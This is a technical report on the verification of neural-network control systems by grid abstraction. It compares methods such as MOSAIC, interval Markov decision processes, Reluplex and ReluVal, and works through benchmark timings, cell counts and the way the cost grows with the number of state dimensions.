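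Methods without a grid can reduce the wrapping effect by drawing boxes less often or using smaller ones. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022), which computes the states that can lead to a given target, puts the equations of all steps into one optimization problem and draws a box only at the step of interest. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) uses several small boxes for each control period instead of one large one. A grid abstraction can't postpone the rounding as the first method does, because its edges connect whole cells.

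### Cells that straddle a change of action

The formula assumes that nearby states have nearby successors. Many learned controllers choose from a short list of actions, and the control jumps at the boundary between two actions. Two states on either side of such a boundary can be arbitrarily close and still have successors a fixed distance apart, so the loop has no Lipschitz constant there.

If a cell straddles the boundary between two control actions, the abstraction has to allow both actions everywhere in the cell. Suppose a pendulum controller pushes left when the pole leans right and pushes right when it leans left. In a cell that contains the upright position, the abstraction also allows the wrong push on each side. A spurious path can include the wrong push every time it returns to such a cell.

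When a cell straddles the boundary between two actions, the distance between their outcomes doesn't depend on the cell's width. In the mountain car problem, pushing right instead of left changes the next velocity by 0.003. The grid of Peper and colleagues has cells 0.0014 wide in velocity, so the two outcomes are about two cells apart. On a grid ten times finer, they would be about 21 cells apart (author's own arithmetic). Smaller cells help only because a smaller share of them straddles the boundary.

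The share of cells that a boundary passes through falls slowly as the grid gets finer. A flat, axis-aligned boundary passes through about m^(n−1) of the m^n cells, or one in m. With 100 intervals per axis, that is 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in four. A slanted or curved boundary passes through more.

### Splitting until the network picks one action

In their 2020 paper, Bacci and Parker deal with the boundary by splitting cells during the analysis. Their program, MOSAIC, starts from boxes of initial states rather than a fixed grid. For each box and each action, it adds a layer to the network whose output is negative where the network chooses the action and positive where it doesn't. It then bounds this output over the box. If the upper bound is negative, the network chooses the action everywhere in the box, and if the lower bound is positive, it never does. Otherwise, MOSAIC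 cuts the box in half along its longest side and repeats the test on each half until the bounds settle the choice or the pieces reach a minimum size.

Each piece with a known action then produces a new box of next states. This method does not round the boxes to grid cells, but it still has the wrapping effect, and the number of boxes grows with every step.

Bacci and Parker tested the program on a pendulum and a cart-pole whose actuators sometimes stick, so that an action takes effect twice with probability 0.2. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons, and the computer had four cores and 64 GB of memory. The analysis covered a horizon of 7 steps for both problems. The pendulum model had up to about 160,000 states before refinement and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of it. In each round, the program splits starting boxes with a high bound on the failure probability and recomputes what follows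 from them. The cart-pole model had about 75,000 states. The pendulum took roughly 50 minutes and the cart-pole roughly 30.

The two-variable problem produced about twice as many states as the four-variable problem. Bacci and Parker don't explain the difference. The count depends on how often the boxes cross a boundary between actions and how quickly they spread, and both can matter more than the number of variables over so few steps.

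The refinement found new safe regions among the pendulum's starting states, but every pendulum run with a horizon beyond 7 timed out because the number of states exploded. Bacci (2021) reports these timeouts in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments.

### Controllers that choose at random

The controllers in the 2022 paper by Bacci and Parker choose their actions at random, so splitting cells until the network picks a single action in each is impossible. The finite model is therefore an interval Markov decision process (IMDP). Its cells are polyhedra whose faces point in a fixed set of directions. The simplest are rectangles, while octagons also have diagonal faces, so they can bound the sum and difference of two variables.

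The program finds the interval for each action's probability using mixed-integer linear programming, a form of optimization with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each hidden neuron outputs either zero or its input, and a 0-or-1 variable indicates which. For each action, the program runs two optimizations to find the smallest and largest values of the corresponding network output over the cell. It then converts these values into bounds on the probabilities.

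The printed formula for this conversion seems to contain an error. An action's highest probability comes from the upper bound on its own output and the lower bounds on the other outputs, but the formula uses one minus each lower bound instead. With two actions whose outputs are exactly 0 and −5, the first has a probability of 0.993, but the formula gives an "upper bound" of 0.002 (author's own arithmetic). If the program used the formula as printed, its failure bounds would not be sound.

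The program splits cells until no action's probability varies by more than a threshold within any cell. To choose a cut, it samples the network at 1,000 points in the cell and looks for the direction and position that best separate high probabilities from low ones. It runs the slow exact optimization only if the sampled probabilities vary by no more than the threshold, since a larger variation already shows that the cell must be split.

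A loose threshold matters because errors compound along a path. Suppose a crash requires six wrong actions in a row and the controller's actual probability of taking the wrong action is 0.3 each time, so the chance of a crash is 0.0007. If the interval in each cell extends 0.5 above the actual probability, the model's upper bound on the chance of a crash is 0.8^6 = 0.26. With a threshold of 0.33, the bound can be as high as 0.63^6 = 0.06 (author's own arithmetic). Bacci writes that the interval for a path of k steps is narrower than the threshold to the power of k, but this doesn't hold in general. For example, two steps with the interval [0.5, 0.8] give [0.25, 0.64], which is wider than the interval for one step.

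### Tighter bounds on cruise control

In the cruise control problem, the controller chooses between accelerating and braking. The cars start 3 to 10 metres apart, the ego car drives at 26 to 32 metres per second, and a failure is a collision within 7 steps. Bacci and Parker allowed three hours per run on a four-core computer and usually report the longest horizon they could check in that time. In the table, "custom" means polyhedra whose slanted faces follow the network's decision boundary. The last figure in each entry is an upper bound on the probability of failure.

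| Threshold | Shape | Without merging | With merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rectangles | 8,395 states, 64 min, 0.17 | 3,776 states, 29 min, 0.62 |
| 0.5 | octagons | 5,895 states, 52 min, 0.12 | 3,063 states, 30 min, 0.12 |
| 0.5 | custom | 6,178 states, 48 min, 0.16 | 4,045 states, 34 min, 0.53 |
| 0.33 | rectangles | 24,184 states, 176 min, 0.040 | 10,702 states, 85 min, 0.084 |
| 0.33 | octagons | 16,899 states, 152 min, 0.031 | 6,394 states, 60 min, 0.078 |
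| 0.33 | custom | 14,626 states, 113 min, 0.038 | 9,234 states, 70 min, 0.47 |

For rectangles without merging, tightening the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 nearly triples both the number of states and the running time, and lowers the bound from 0.17 to 0.040. The run with the tighter threshold finished four minutes before the time limit, so a much tighter threshold would have exceeded the limit.

Octagons need about 30% fewer states than rectangles at both thresholds and give lower bounds. The time falls by less, 14% to 19%.

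Merging replaces a new cell with an earlier one that contains it. This cuts the time for rectangles by half or more, but it is another form of outward rounding, since the earlier cell contains states that the new one doesn't. At the looser threshold, merging raises the bound for rectangles from 0.17 to 0.62 and leaves the bound for octagons at 0.12. At the tighter threshold, it more than doubles the bound for octagons.

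If all the runs use the same trained network, the best of the twelve bounds applies to every row. The true failure probability is then at most 0.031, and the bound of 0.62 is at least 20 times too high. A hand calculation also suggests a low risk. A car that starts at the worst corner, 3 metres behind and 4 metres per second too fast, closes 3.01 metres in seven steps of 0.1 seconds (the time step in the 2021 paper) if it accelerates throughout. Braking in any one of the first six steps prevents a collision within the horizon. Even a controller that chose between braking and accelerating by coin toss would crash from this corner with probability 0.016 (author's own arithmetic).

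The two causes of failure can occur separately, because a cell in which the controller behaves almost uniformly may still be far too large to follow the car's movement. In one illustration in Bacci's thesis, 450 rectangles, 334 octagons or 25 custom polyhedra are enough to describe a network's decisions in the same part of the state space. Yet with merging, the custom polyhedra gave much worse bounds than octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect that the polyhedra group large areas together and eventually overlap with the unsafe region.

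### A failure that exists only in the model

The clearest case of a false alarm is a third problem from the 2022 paper, in which a paddle has to keep a ball bouncing. The state is the ball's height and velocity, and the horizon is 20 steps. The analysis with octagons proves that the failure probability is zero, so any higher bound is over-approximation.

| Starting velocities | Shape | Merging | States | Time | Bound |
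|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 to 0 | rectangles | yes | 411 | 1 min | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | rectangles | yes | 7,796 | 30 min | 0.63 |
| −1 to 1 | rectangles | no | 23,337 | 91 min | 0.006 |
| −1 to 1 | octagons | yes | 6,273 | 33 min | 0 |
| −1 to 1 | octagons | no | 16,837 | 111 min | 0 |

With merging and the larger set of starting states, rectangles give a bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure, even though the ball can't fail. The program created a few large rectangles that contained most of the other cells and overlapped the unsafe region. Refinement didn't split them because the action probabilities inside them already varied by less than the threshold of 0.1. The splitting rule depends only on the network's output, so it can leave cells that are much too coarse for the dynamics.

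The larger starting set covers 20 times the area of the smaller one, and the model for rectangles with merging is 19 times as large. Dimension, horizon and threshold are the same in both runs.

### A pendulum that uses up three hours

The pendulum in the 2022 paper has two variables and starts within 0.05 of upright in both angle and angular velocity. The controller can push left, push right or do nothing. With rectangles, a threshold of 0.5 and a horizon of 6, the model has 14,726 states and takes 71 minutes with merging. The bound on failure is 0.057. Runs with lower thresholds timed out. According to Bacci, so did runs with octagons at the same horizon and with rectangles at horizon 7.

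Without merging, the model has 16,695 states and takes 69 minutes, with the same bound. Bacci and Parker say that merging can reduce the runtime here without raising the bound, but in these two runs it reduced the number of states by only 12% and did not shorten the runtime.

The timeout at horizon 7 is expected if growth continues at a constant rate. The model grows from one state to 16,695 in six steps, or about fivefold per step. If the time grows at the same rate, a seventh step would take it to almost six hours, about twice the limit (author's own arithmetic). The three actions account for a factor of 3 per step, and cell splitting and the number of starting cells can account for the rest.

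Lowering the threshold increases the number of cells more sharply in higher dimensions. Where the probability of an action changes smoothly, halving the threshold means halving the cell width, which can multiply the number of cells by 2^n in n dimensions. The increase can be smaller because not every part of the state space needs the extra precision. In a two-dimensional test with a bell-shaped probability function, Bacci needed 111 octagons for a threshold of 0.3 and 573 for 0.1. That is about five times as many, rather than the nine times that would result from making every cell a third as wide.

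### Horizon, precision and dimension

The formula for w(k) lets us change the dimension alone, which none of these benchmark comparisons does. Suppose the whole range of each axis is safe and the tracked set from a single cell must not outgrow it. For L = 1.2, the grid then needs 58.1 intervals per axis for a horizon of 10, and 412 for a horizon of 20. The table shows the longest horizon that a uniform grid of 10^7 cells allows (author's own arithmetic).

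| State dimension | L = 1.2, without rounding | L = 1.2, with rounding | L = 1.5, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 31 | 15 |
| 4 | 22 | 9 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 | 3 |

These horizons assume that the system starts in the middle of the safe range, which is optimistic because real systems rarely do. They also assume worst-case growth at every step, which is pessimistic because such growth seldom occurs. Even so, a long horizon can exceed the budget with only two variables. For large k, the grid needs about (1 + 2/(L − 1)) × L^k intervals per axis, so each further step multiplies the number of cells by L^n. For L = 1.2, that factor is about 1.4 in two dimensions and 3 in six.

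In 2021, Bacci and colleagues tried to prove safety over unlimited time for a cruise control problem with six variables. Rectangles produced a false collision because they don't track the gap between the cars. Octagons do, but they also bound each car's absolute position, which grows forever, so the program kept producing new cells. The team then used polyhedra that bound the gap, the difference in speed, the lead car's speed and the ego car's acceleration, but left the absolute positions unbounded. With these, it proved 20 of 22 controllers safe, in 171 seconds and with 610 polyhedra on average.

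This problem has three times as many variables as the pendulum that timed out at horizon 7. The comparison is imperfect because the 2021 controllers are deterministic and the cars' motion is linear for a given action. Still, with the right shapes, the proof needed precision in only a few directions, and once the program found a set of states that the loop never leaves, the proof held for any horizon.

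When the researchers added an error of up to 0.05 to the controllers' measurements, the program proved only 5 of the 22 controllers safe. They conclude that few controllers remain safe under this disturbance, but a failed proof can also result from over-approximation or the 300-second time limit.

The 2022 pendulum run used up its time on far fewer cells than the 10^7 in the table. It processed about 3.5 states per second, while the search by Jin and colleagues handled more than 1,000 mountain car cells per second. At 3.5 states per second, three hours is enough for about 37,000 states, or a uniform grid with 193 intervals per axis in two dimensions and 13 in four (author's arithmetic).

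## The cost of computing transitions between cells

Much of the difference in speed between Bacci and Parker's 2022 program and the search by Jin and colleagues comes from the work each does inside a cell. For a grid of N cells, the running time is roughly

T = N × (time to bound the network + time to compute the next-state set + time to find the successors)

N grows as m^n. The time per cell can also grow with n, though the three terms behave very differently.

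### Bounding the network's output over a cell

A small network shows how the bounding methods differ. It has one input x and two hidden neurons of the common type called ReLU, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged:

N(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5)

The output is 0 for negative x, rises to 0.5 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0.5.

Interval propagation computes a minimum and a maximum for every neuron, layer by layer. For x between −1 and 1, the first neuron lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5. The computed range for their difference is therefore −0.5 to 1, three times as wide as the true range, because the method treats the two neurons as independent although both depend on the same x.

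Linear relaxation keeps some of this dependence. If a neuron's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the method replaces the graph of max(0, z) with a triangle in which the output is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). These conditions are linear, so a linear program can find the smallest and largest output they allow.

An exact solver has to consider both cases for each neuron that could be on or off within the cell, so k such neurons can lead to 2^k combinations. Good solvers rule out many combinations at once, but no known method avoids exponential time on every network. Checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, as Xiang and Johnson (2018) point out in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*.

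The table gives the bounds for smaller and smaller cells (author's own arithmetic).

| Cell | Exact range | Interval propagation | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| x from −1 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| x from 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| x from 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

In the last cell both neurons are active everywhere, so the network's output is a straight line there and the relaxation is exact. Interval propagation still gives a range twice as wide as the cell, and further cuts to the right of 0.5 reduce its error only in proportion to the cell width.

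Small cells also help exact solvers, because a neuron needs two cases only if its input is zero somewhere in the cell. Julian and Kochenderfer note that many verification tools run faster on tighter input bounds, so checking many small regions may take no longer than checking a few large ones. This offsets some of the extra computation a fine grid requires, but only until no neuron needs two cases. After that, halving the cell width doubles the number of queries along each axis without reducing the number of cases in each query.

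Network size affects the methods differently. Interval propagation does a fixed amount of work per weight, in total about as much as evaluating the network twice. A linear program has a few variables and constraints per neuron, and its solution time grows polynomially with their number. For an exact solver, the exponent k can grow with the number of neurons. The methods also differ in which activation functions they handle. Xiang and Johnson observe that controllers for nonlinear systems often use smooth activation functions such as tanh, but that most new tools at the time handled only ReLU. Their method, which also uses linear programming, handles most activation functions.

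The state dimension adds little to the computation needed to bound the network's output over one cell. Julian and Kochenderfer's mountain car network has two inputs, five hidden layers of 30 neurons and three outputs, for a total of 3,750 weights. A third state variable would add 30 weights, or 0.8% (author's own arithmetic). Dimension does matter for tools that tighten their bounds by splitting the cell, since halving a cell along each of its n axes produces 2^n pieces.

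### Seconds or hours for the same mountain car

Julian and Kochenderfer ran two verification tools on the same 341,523 cells, along with the random sampling described in the first section. ReluVal uses symbolic intervals, carrying formulas in x through the network instead of numbers where it can. It then tightens the bounds until it finds a proof or a counterexample. Reluplex is an exact solver. All times are for a single processor, and the times per cell were calculated for this report.

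| Method | Total time | Time per cell | Actions found, summed over cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random samples | 173 s | 0.5 ms | 344,126 |
| ReluVal | 73 s | 0.2 ms | 344,127 |
| Reluplex | 57,360 s | 168 ms | 344,130 |

ReluVal produced a proof in less time than it took to test a hundred samples. Reluplex took almost 16 hours, 786 times as long, and its answer was slightly worse. Because of its numerical tolerance, it reported three extra actions that occur just outside the cells in question.

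By the formula n = log N / log m, a program that takes 786 times as long per cell can handle about 1.4 fewer dimensions in the same time, at 100 intervals per axis (author's own arithmetic). The choice of tool therefore makes a large difference, but both tools date from before 2019, and this comparison doesn't show how current solvers would perform.

Cells rarely straddle a boundary between actions. The 341,523 cells contain 344,127 actions in total, so at most 2,604 cells, or 0.8%, contain more than one.

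Computing how the set of reachable cells changes over time took only a couple of seconds. For this two-variable problem, computing the network's bounds took almost all the time, even with the faster tool. Those bounds don't depend on the car's equations, so an analyst who wants to try another disturbance level can reuse them and repeat only the reachable-cell computation.

### Nine networks for avoiding a collision

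Julian and Kochenderfer's second example is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for commercial aircraft. Once per second, the controller gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It has to prevent the aircraft from coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of an intruder in level flight.

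The state has four variables: the intruder's relative altitude, the aircraft's own climb rate, the time until the two lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Each previous advisory has its own network, with five hidden layers of 20 neurons and nine outputs, and the controller picks the advisory with the highest output.

Only two of these variables, altitude and climb rate, need to be divided into intervals. The previous advisory has nine values, and the time counts down from 40 to 0 in whole seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer used 231 grid points for altitude and 44 for climb rate, which enclose 230 × 43 = 9,890 rectangles. The whole grid therefore has 9,890 × 41 × 9, or about 3.65 million cells, which matches their figure. The rectangles cover a smaller range of altitudes near zero, where a collision can happen. On average, they are 26 feet high and 116 feet per minute wide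 (author's own arithmetic).

With nine possible advisories per cell, the analysis needed 32.8 million queries, which took Reluplex 175 processor-hours. This was 11 times as long as for the mountain car, on 10.7 times as many cells. The time per cell was therefore nearly the same, about 0.17 seconds. However, each query took an average of 19 milliseconds, compared with 56 for the mountain car, whose network has 50% more hidden neurons and twice as many weights (author's own arithmetic). Network size probably explains part of the difference, but the cells also differ.

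Julian and Kochenderfer don't give a ReluVal time for the aircraft. If each query took 71 microseconds, as with the mountain car, the aircraft queries would together take about 40 minutes (this report's calculation).

The search found each cell's successors by computing the lowest and highest altitude and climb rate that the pilot's assumed accelerations allow. It proved that the aircraft never gets too close to another aircraft. The proof failed when the pilot could accelerate at up to half the acceleration of gravity. It also failed when the pilot could react up to three seconds late, since each cell then needs the successors for every advisory of the last few seconds. A rule against reversing the direction of the advisories more than once restored the guarantee for late reactions.

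The example tests the effect of dimension less well than its four variables suggest, because its 3.65 million cells are 369 copies of a two-dimensional grid. A grid with 100 intervals on each of four continuous axes would have 100 million cells. At 0.17 seconds per cell, Reluplex would need 17 million seconds, or about 200 days on a single processor (author's own arithmetic).

### Successors multiply across axes

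Once the program has a box of next states, it must find the cells the box touches. On an axis with cells of width w, a box of length ℓ touches 1 + ℓ/w intervals on average if it lands at a random position. As the first section showed, the total number of cells is the product of the numbers of intervals on each axis. In that section's mountain car example, the box was 0.22 long on an axis with cells of width 0.2, and 0.0204 long on an axis with cells of width 0.02. The average is therefore 2.1 × 2.02 ≈ 4.2 successor cells, and the actual number was 4.

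If the box is s times as wide as a cell on every axis, the average is (1 + s)^n (author's own arithmetic):

| State dimension | s = 1 | s = 1.2 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 23 | 81 |
| 6 | 64 | 113 | 729 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,656 | 59,049 |

The whole graph has N times as many edges as a single cell, or (m(1 + s))^n. With s = 1, a grid with 30 intervals per axis has as many edges as a grid with 60 intervals per axis has cells.

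A program can sometimes represent these successors without listing them. On a uniform grid, dividing the box's lower and upper bounds by the cell widths gives the first and last interval on each axis, and these 2n numbers describe the block. But a search that visits every edge still has to go through the block cell by cell.

Weber, Rungger and Reissig (2017), in *Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions*, turn this count into a theorem for systems with known equations. Let ηᵢ be the cell width on axis i. The expected number of successors for one cell and one control input is

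E(η) = product over i of (pᵢ + Aᵢ₁η₁ + … + Aᵢₙηₙ) / ηᵢ

The matrix A is the identity plus a growth matrix, whose entry (i, j) bounds how much each unit of cell width on axis j adds to the width of the next box on axis i. The identity gives the "1 +" in the simpler formula. The vector p contains the widening from disturbances and measurement errors. The theorem assumes that the centre of the next box falls uniformly at random within a cell. The centre isn't random in a deterministic system, so for real systems the formula is a prediction and not a guarantee.

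The term pᵢ/ηᵢ grows as the cells shrink, because the disturbance stays the same size and so covers more of them. Once this term dominates, halving all cell widths multiplies the number of successors per cell by almost 2^n. It also multiplies the number of cells by 2^n, so the number of edges grows by a factor of nearly 4^n, or 256 in four dimensions.

### Better proportions for the same number of cells

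The formula also shows that the shape of the cells matters. Take the small-angle pendulum from the first section with a fixed torque. The next angle depends on θ + 0.1ω and the next velocity on ω + θ. If velocity cells are r times as wide as angle cells, the expected number of successors is

E = (2 + 0.1r)(2 + 1/r)

With r = 1 this gives 6.3 successors. The minimum is 5.4, at r = √10 ≈ 3.2, and r = 0.1 gives 24 (author's own arithmetic). Cells that are wide in angle relative to velocity have more successors because the full spread in angle carries over into the next velocity, while only a tenth of the spread in velocity carries over into the next angle.

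With more variables, finding the minimum for a fixed cell volume is a non-convex problem, so a search can stop at a point that is not the true minimum. Weber and colleagues prove that the problem becomes convex when written in the logarithms of the widths, so standard methods find the best proportions.

The test system was a double pendulum, two poles joined end to end and mounted on a cart. The model omitted the cart's position and speed, so the state consisted of two angles and two angular velocities. The controller could choose among five accelerations of the cart.

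| | Equal division | Optimized proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals per axis | 118, 118, 118, 118 | 114, 378, 67, 67 |
| Cells | 194 million | 193 million |
| Transitions | 55.7 billion | 30.3 billion |
| Predicted transitions | 54.6 billion | 30.0 billion |
| Successors per cell and input | 57 | 31 |
| Processor time | 2.5 hours | 73 minutes |
| Memory | 206 GB | 134 GB |

Optimizing the grid cut transitions by 46%, time by 51% and memory by 35%, and the prediction was within 2% of the actual count. The optimization also made the control problem, which was unsolvable on the first grid, solvable because fewer of the transitions were spurious. The author calculated the optimized cell count and the successors per cell.

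That last effect may matter more than the time saved. At this resolution, having 1.8 times fewer transitions offsets the growth from only about a tenth of an additional state dimension (author's own calculation).

### From two to ten dimensions

Comparisons across benchmarks mix the effect of dimension with the effects of cell width, horizon and other factors. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, by Sun and Shoukry (2021), varies the dimension of one simple system. The second section gave the total times, which are broken down here to show where the time went. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

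| n | Cells | Next-state sets | Graph | Sets, per cell | Graph, per pair of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 0.6 s | 0.7 s | 9 ms | 147 µs |
| 4 | 276 | 2.7 s | 2.6 s | 10 ms | 34 µs |
| 6 | 1,104 | 11.7 s | 34.2 s | 11 ms | 28 µs |
| 8 | 4,416 | 57.1 s | 521 s | 13 ms | 27 µs |
| 10 | 17,664 | 258.1 s | 9,840 s | 15 ms | 32 µs |

Computing a next-state set takes only 1.7 times as long in ten dimensions as in two, but building the graph takes 14,000 times as long and accounts for 97% of the total time at n = 10. From four dimensions on, each fourfold increase in the number of cells multiplies the graph time by 13 to 19, close to the factor of 16 expected from quadratic growth, so the time per pair of cells is nearly constant.

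Sun and Shoukry write that execution time grows linearly with the number of cells. In their other experiment, with a wheeled robot that has three state variables, the time to compute the next-state sets did grow roughly linearly, but the time to build the transition graph grew faster. Going from 552 to 1,104 cells raised the graph time from 82 to 333 seconds, and in all six such comparisons, doubling the number of cells multiplied the graph time by 3.9 to 4.3.

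The program probably tests every box against every cell, which would explain the quadratic growth. Julian and Kochenderfer's printed algorithm contains the same loop, but their program can hardly have run it as written, because 341,523 cells make 117 billion pairs, too many to test in a couple of seconds. On a uniform grid, the division described above avoids the loop, so quadratic growth isn't inherent to the method.

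The dimension sweep has another possible explanation. As the second section showed, each added axis has only the equivalent of two intervals. If every box touches both, the number of successors also doubles with each axis, and the number of edges grows 16-fold for every two axes, even without a wasteful loop. Such a graph would be nearly useless because it would give no information about the added variables. The sweep is consistent with both causes, and the source's table doesn't include the number of safe cells.

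The system is about as easy as possible. Sun and Shoukry call it a chain of integrators but give the identity matrix for its dynamics, so every variable keeps its value without control, and nothing stretches or rotates the cells.

The sweep also includes no network verification, because Sun and Shoukry build the graph before training, for all controllers that are piecewise linear with coefficients in a given range. They divide that range into blocks and compute one next-state set for each cell and block. With n state dimensions and two control inputs, each linear piece has 2(n + 1) coefficients, which is 6 at n = 2 and 22 at n = 10. They kept the number of blocks fixed as n increased. Splitting each coefficient's range in two would have taken 64 blocks at n = 2 and 4.2 million at n = 10 (this report's calculation).

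### The same kind of grid without a network

If neural networks were what limited these methods to a few dimensions, programs that use exact equations should handle many more. Macoveiciuc (2024) tests such a program, his own ABS, on seven systems in *Computational Efficiency in Symbolic Optimal Control*, a dissertation from the Bundeswehr University in Munich. ABS designs a controller instead of checking one, so it tries every input from a finite list in each cell. The cell counts are products of the interval counts he gives.

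| System | n | Cells | Inputs | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 65,536 | 19 | 8 s | 10 MB |
| Jet engine | 2 | 250,000 | 9 | 1.2 s | 29 MB |
| Wheeled robot | 3 | 9 million | 25 | 35 min | 0.6 GB |
| Rocket | 3 | 16 million | 10 | 2.1 min | 0.7 GB |
| Pendulum on a cart | 4 | 256 million | 15 | 24 h | 22 GB |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 1.6 billion | 10 | 19 h | 57 GB |
| Quadcopter | 4 | 729 million | 20 | 61 h | 53 GB |

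The table covers grids with up to four variables. These grids have 25 to 160 times as many cells as the 10^7 at which Jin and colleagues stopped their cart-pole search, but they have no more variables than the cart-pole grid.

Even in four dimensions, ABS had to recompute transitions as needed instead of storing them all, as programs usually do. Macoveiciuc puts the minimum at 2^n transitions per cell and input, at 8 bytes each, if the boxes are at least as wide as the cells. For the double pendulum, that comes to 2 terabytes, twice the memory of his computer. None of the competing programs he tried finished any of the four-variable problems, and he stopped two of the programs after 30 days on the double pendulum.

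He writes that memory is the main reason standard algorithms have failed beyond two dimensions. That is too strong, because a standard program that stored its transitions solved both of his three-variable problems in about ten minutes each, and Weber and colleagues stored a four-variable model. He is still right that memory is a limit, and it runs out even without a neural network in the loop.

The double pendulum grid covers only angles within 0.1 radians of one position and angular velocities up to 0.27, a region about 1/117,000 the volume of the one Weber and colleagues covered (author's calculation). In all three four-variable runs, Macoveiciuc ignored the bounds on numerical errors because his method for computing them is very conservative, so the results fall slightly short of a proof.

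At ReluVal's 0.2 milliseconds per mountain car cell, bounding a network the size of the mountain car one over the 256 million cells of the pendulum on a cart would take roughly 15 hours. A finished controller shortens the rest of the computation, because nearly every cell has only one action instead of a choice among 15 inputs. If the time for the rest falls in proportion, it drops from 24 hours to 1.6. Checking a given network could then take 17 hours, less than designing a controller without one. With Reluplex, the same check would take 1.4 years (author's own arithmetic, which ignores differences between the computers).

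A fifth variable with 80 intervals would multiply the number of cells by 80 and the successors per cell by at least 2. The design run without a network would go from one day to about 160 days, and its memory from 22 GB to 1.8 TB. The check with ReluVal would take about two months. ABS couldn't number the grid's 20 billion cells, because its 32-bit indices end at 4.3 billion (author's own arithmetic).

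## Neural dynamics models and the storage of transition probabilities

In a loop without noise, a cell's successors are only the cells that its box of next states touches. On the first double pendulum grid, there were 57 per input. With Gaussian noise, every cell can be reached from every cell, because the Gaussian density is never zero. A grid with N cells then has N² transitions for each action, and the interval Markov decision process (IMDP) needs a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each transition.

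A program has to compute these bounds, store them and go through them again at every time step. Mathiesen, Haesaert and Laurenti (2025), in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions*, consider memory the main bottleneck of such methods. At 8 bytes per number, a model with |A| actions and m intervals on each of n axes takes

memory = 16 |A| N² bytes = 16 |A| m^(2n) bytes

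A grid with k intervals per axis has kⁿ cells in n dimensions, and bounding the transition probability from each cell to every cell takes k²ⁿ pairs of bounds per action. A five-dimensional model therefore has as many pairs of bounds per action as a ten-dimensional grid has cells. Adding an axis with ten intervals multiplies the memory by 100 (own calculation).

### From a cell to a pair of probabilities

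Adams and colleagues build such models for neural dynamics models. For one starting cell and one action, their method works as follows.

1. Rescale the state space. Noise can be stronger in some directions than in others, or correlated between variables. A change of coordinates makes it independent on every axis, with a standard deviation of 1, and the grid uses the new coordinates.

2. Bound the network with linear functions. For each output, one linear function stays below the network everywhere in the cell and another stays above it. This is the linear relaxation from the previous section, carried through all the layers.

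3. Evaluate these functions at the corners of the cell. A cell has 2^n corners, which makes 4 in two dimensions and 32 in five. At each corner the lower and upper functions span a small box. The convex hull of these boxes, the smallest convex shape that contains them all, then contains every next state the network can predict from the cell.

4. Write down the probability of landing in a target cell. If the network predicts z on some axis and the target cell runs from a to b there, the probability on that axis is ½[erf((z − a)/√2) − erf((z − b)/√2)], where erf is the error function, a standard function for areas under the bell curve. Since the noise is independent on each axis, the probability for the whole cell is the product over the axes.

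5. Find the smallest and largest value of this product. On each axis, the probability is highest when the prediction is as close as possible to the centre of the target cell, and lowest when it is as far away as possible. If the program draws a box around the hull, it only has to take the nearest and the farthest point on each axis and multiply.

Without step 5, the program would solve an optimization problem for every pair of cells. The surrounding box makes the bounds looser, so Adams and colleagues use the hull for the lower bounds on target cells that overlap the box. They group the other target cells by the side of the box they lie beyond. All cells in a group have the same nearest and farthest points, so the program finds these once per group, but it still evaluates the product for every pair.

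The 2^n corners of each cell add a second exponential factor, which is small at these dimensions. A program that computes only the surrounding box can avoid this factor, because the sign of each coefficient in a linear function determines which end of the cell in that dimension gives the extreme value.

One extra state represents everything outside the region under study, and the model never leaves that state once it enters. The printed bounds for the transition to this state mistakenly subtract the probability of leaving the region from 1, instead of the probability of staying inside.

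### Noise and the width of the bounds

The gap between the two bounds depends on the size of the noise relative to the cell width. In the following example, the target cell has width 1 on every axis, and the predictions from the starting cell range from the target's centre to half a cell width beyond its edge. All figures are the author's own calculations.

| Standard deviation of the noise, in cell widths | Bounds with one axis | Bounds with five axes |
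|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 to 0.68 | 0.0001 to 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 to 0.20 | 0.00016 to 0.00030 |

When the noise is weak, some states in the starting cell almost certainly enter the target and others almost certainly miss it, so the bounds on the transition probability are practically 0 and 1. The IMDP then holds no more information than a plain graph and has the same spurious paths. When the noise is twice as wide as a cell, the exact starting point has little effect on that probability, so the bounds are close together.

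Loose bounds become looser as the number of axes grows. In the middle row, the upper bound is about 4 times the lower bound with one axis and about 1,500 times with five.

### Planning against the worst case

Once the program has bounds on the transition probabilities, it uses robust value iteration to find the best action in each cell. The value of a cell is the guaranteed minimum probability, under the model, of reaching the goal in the remaining steps. Goal cells start with the value 1 and all others with 0. In each round, the program computes the lowest average successor value that the bounds allow for every cell and action. It then keeps the action with the highest result for each cell.

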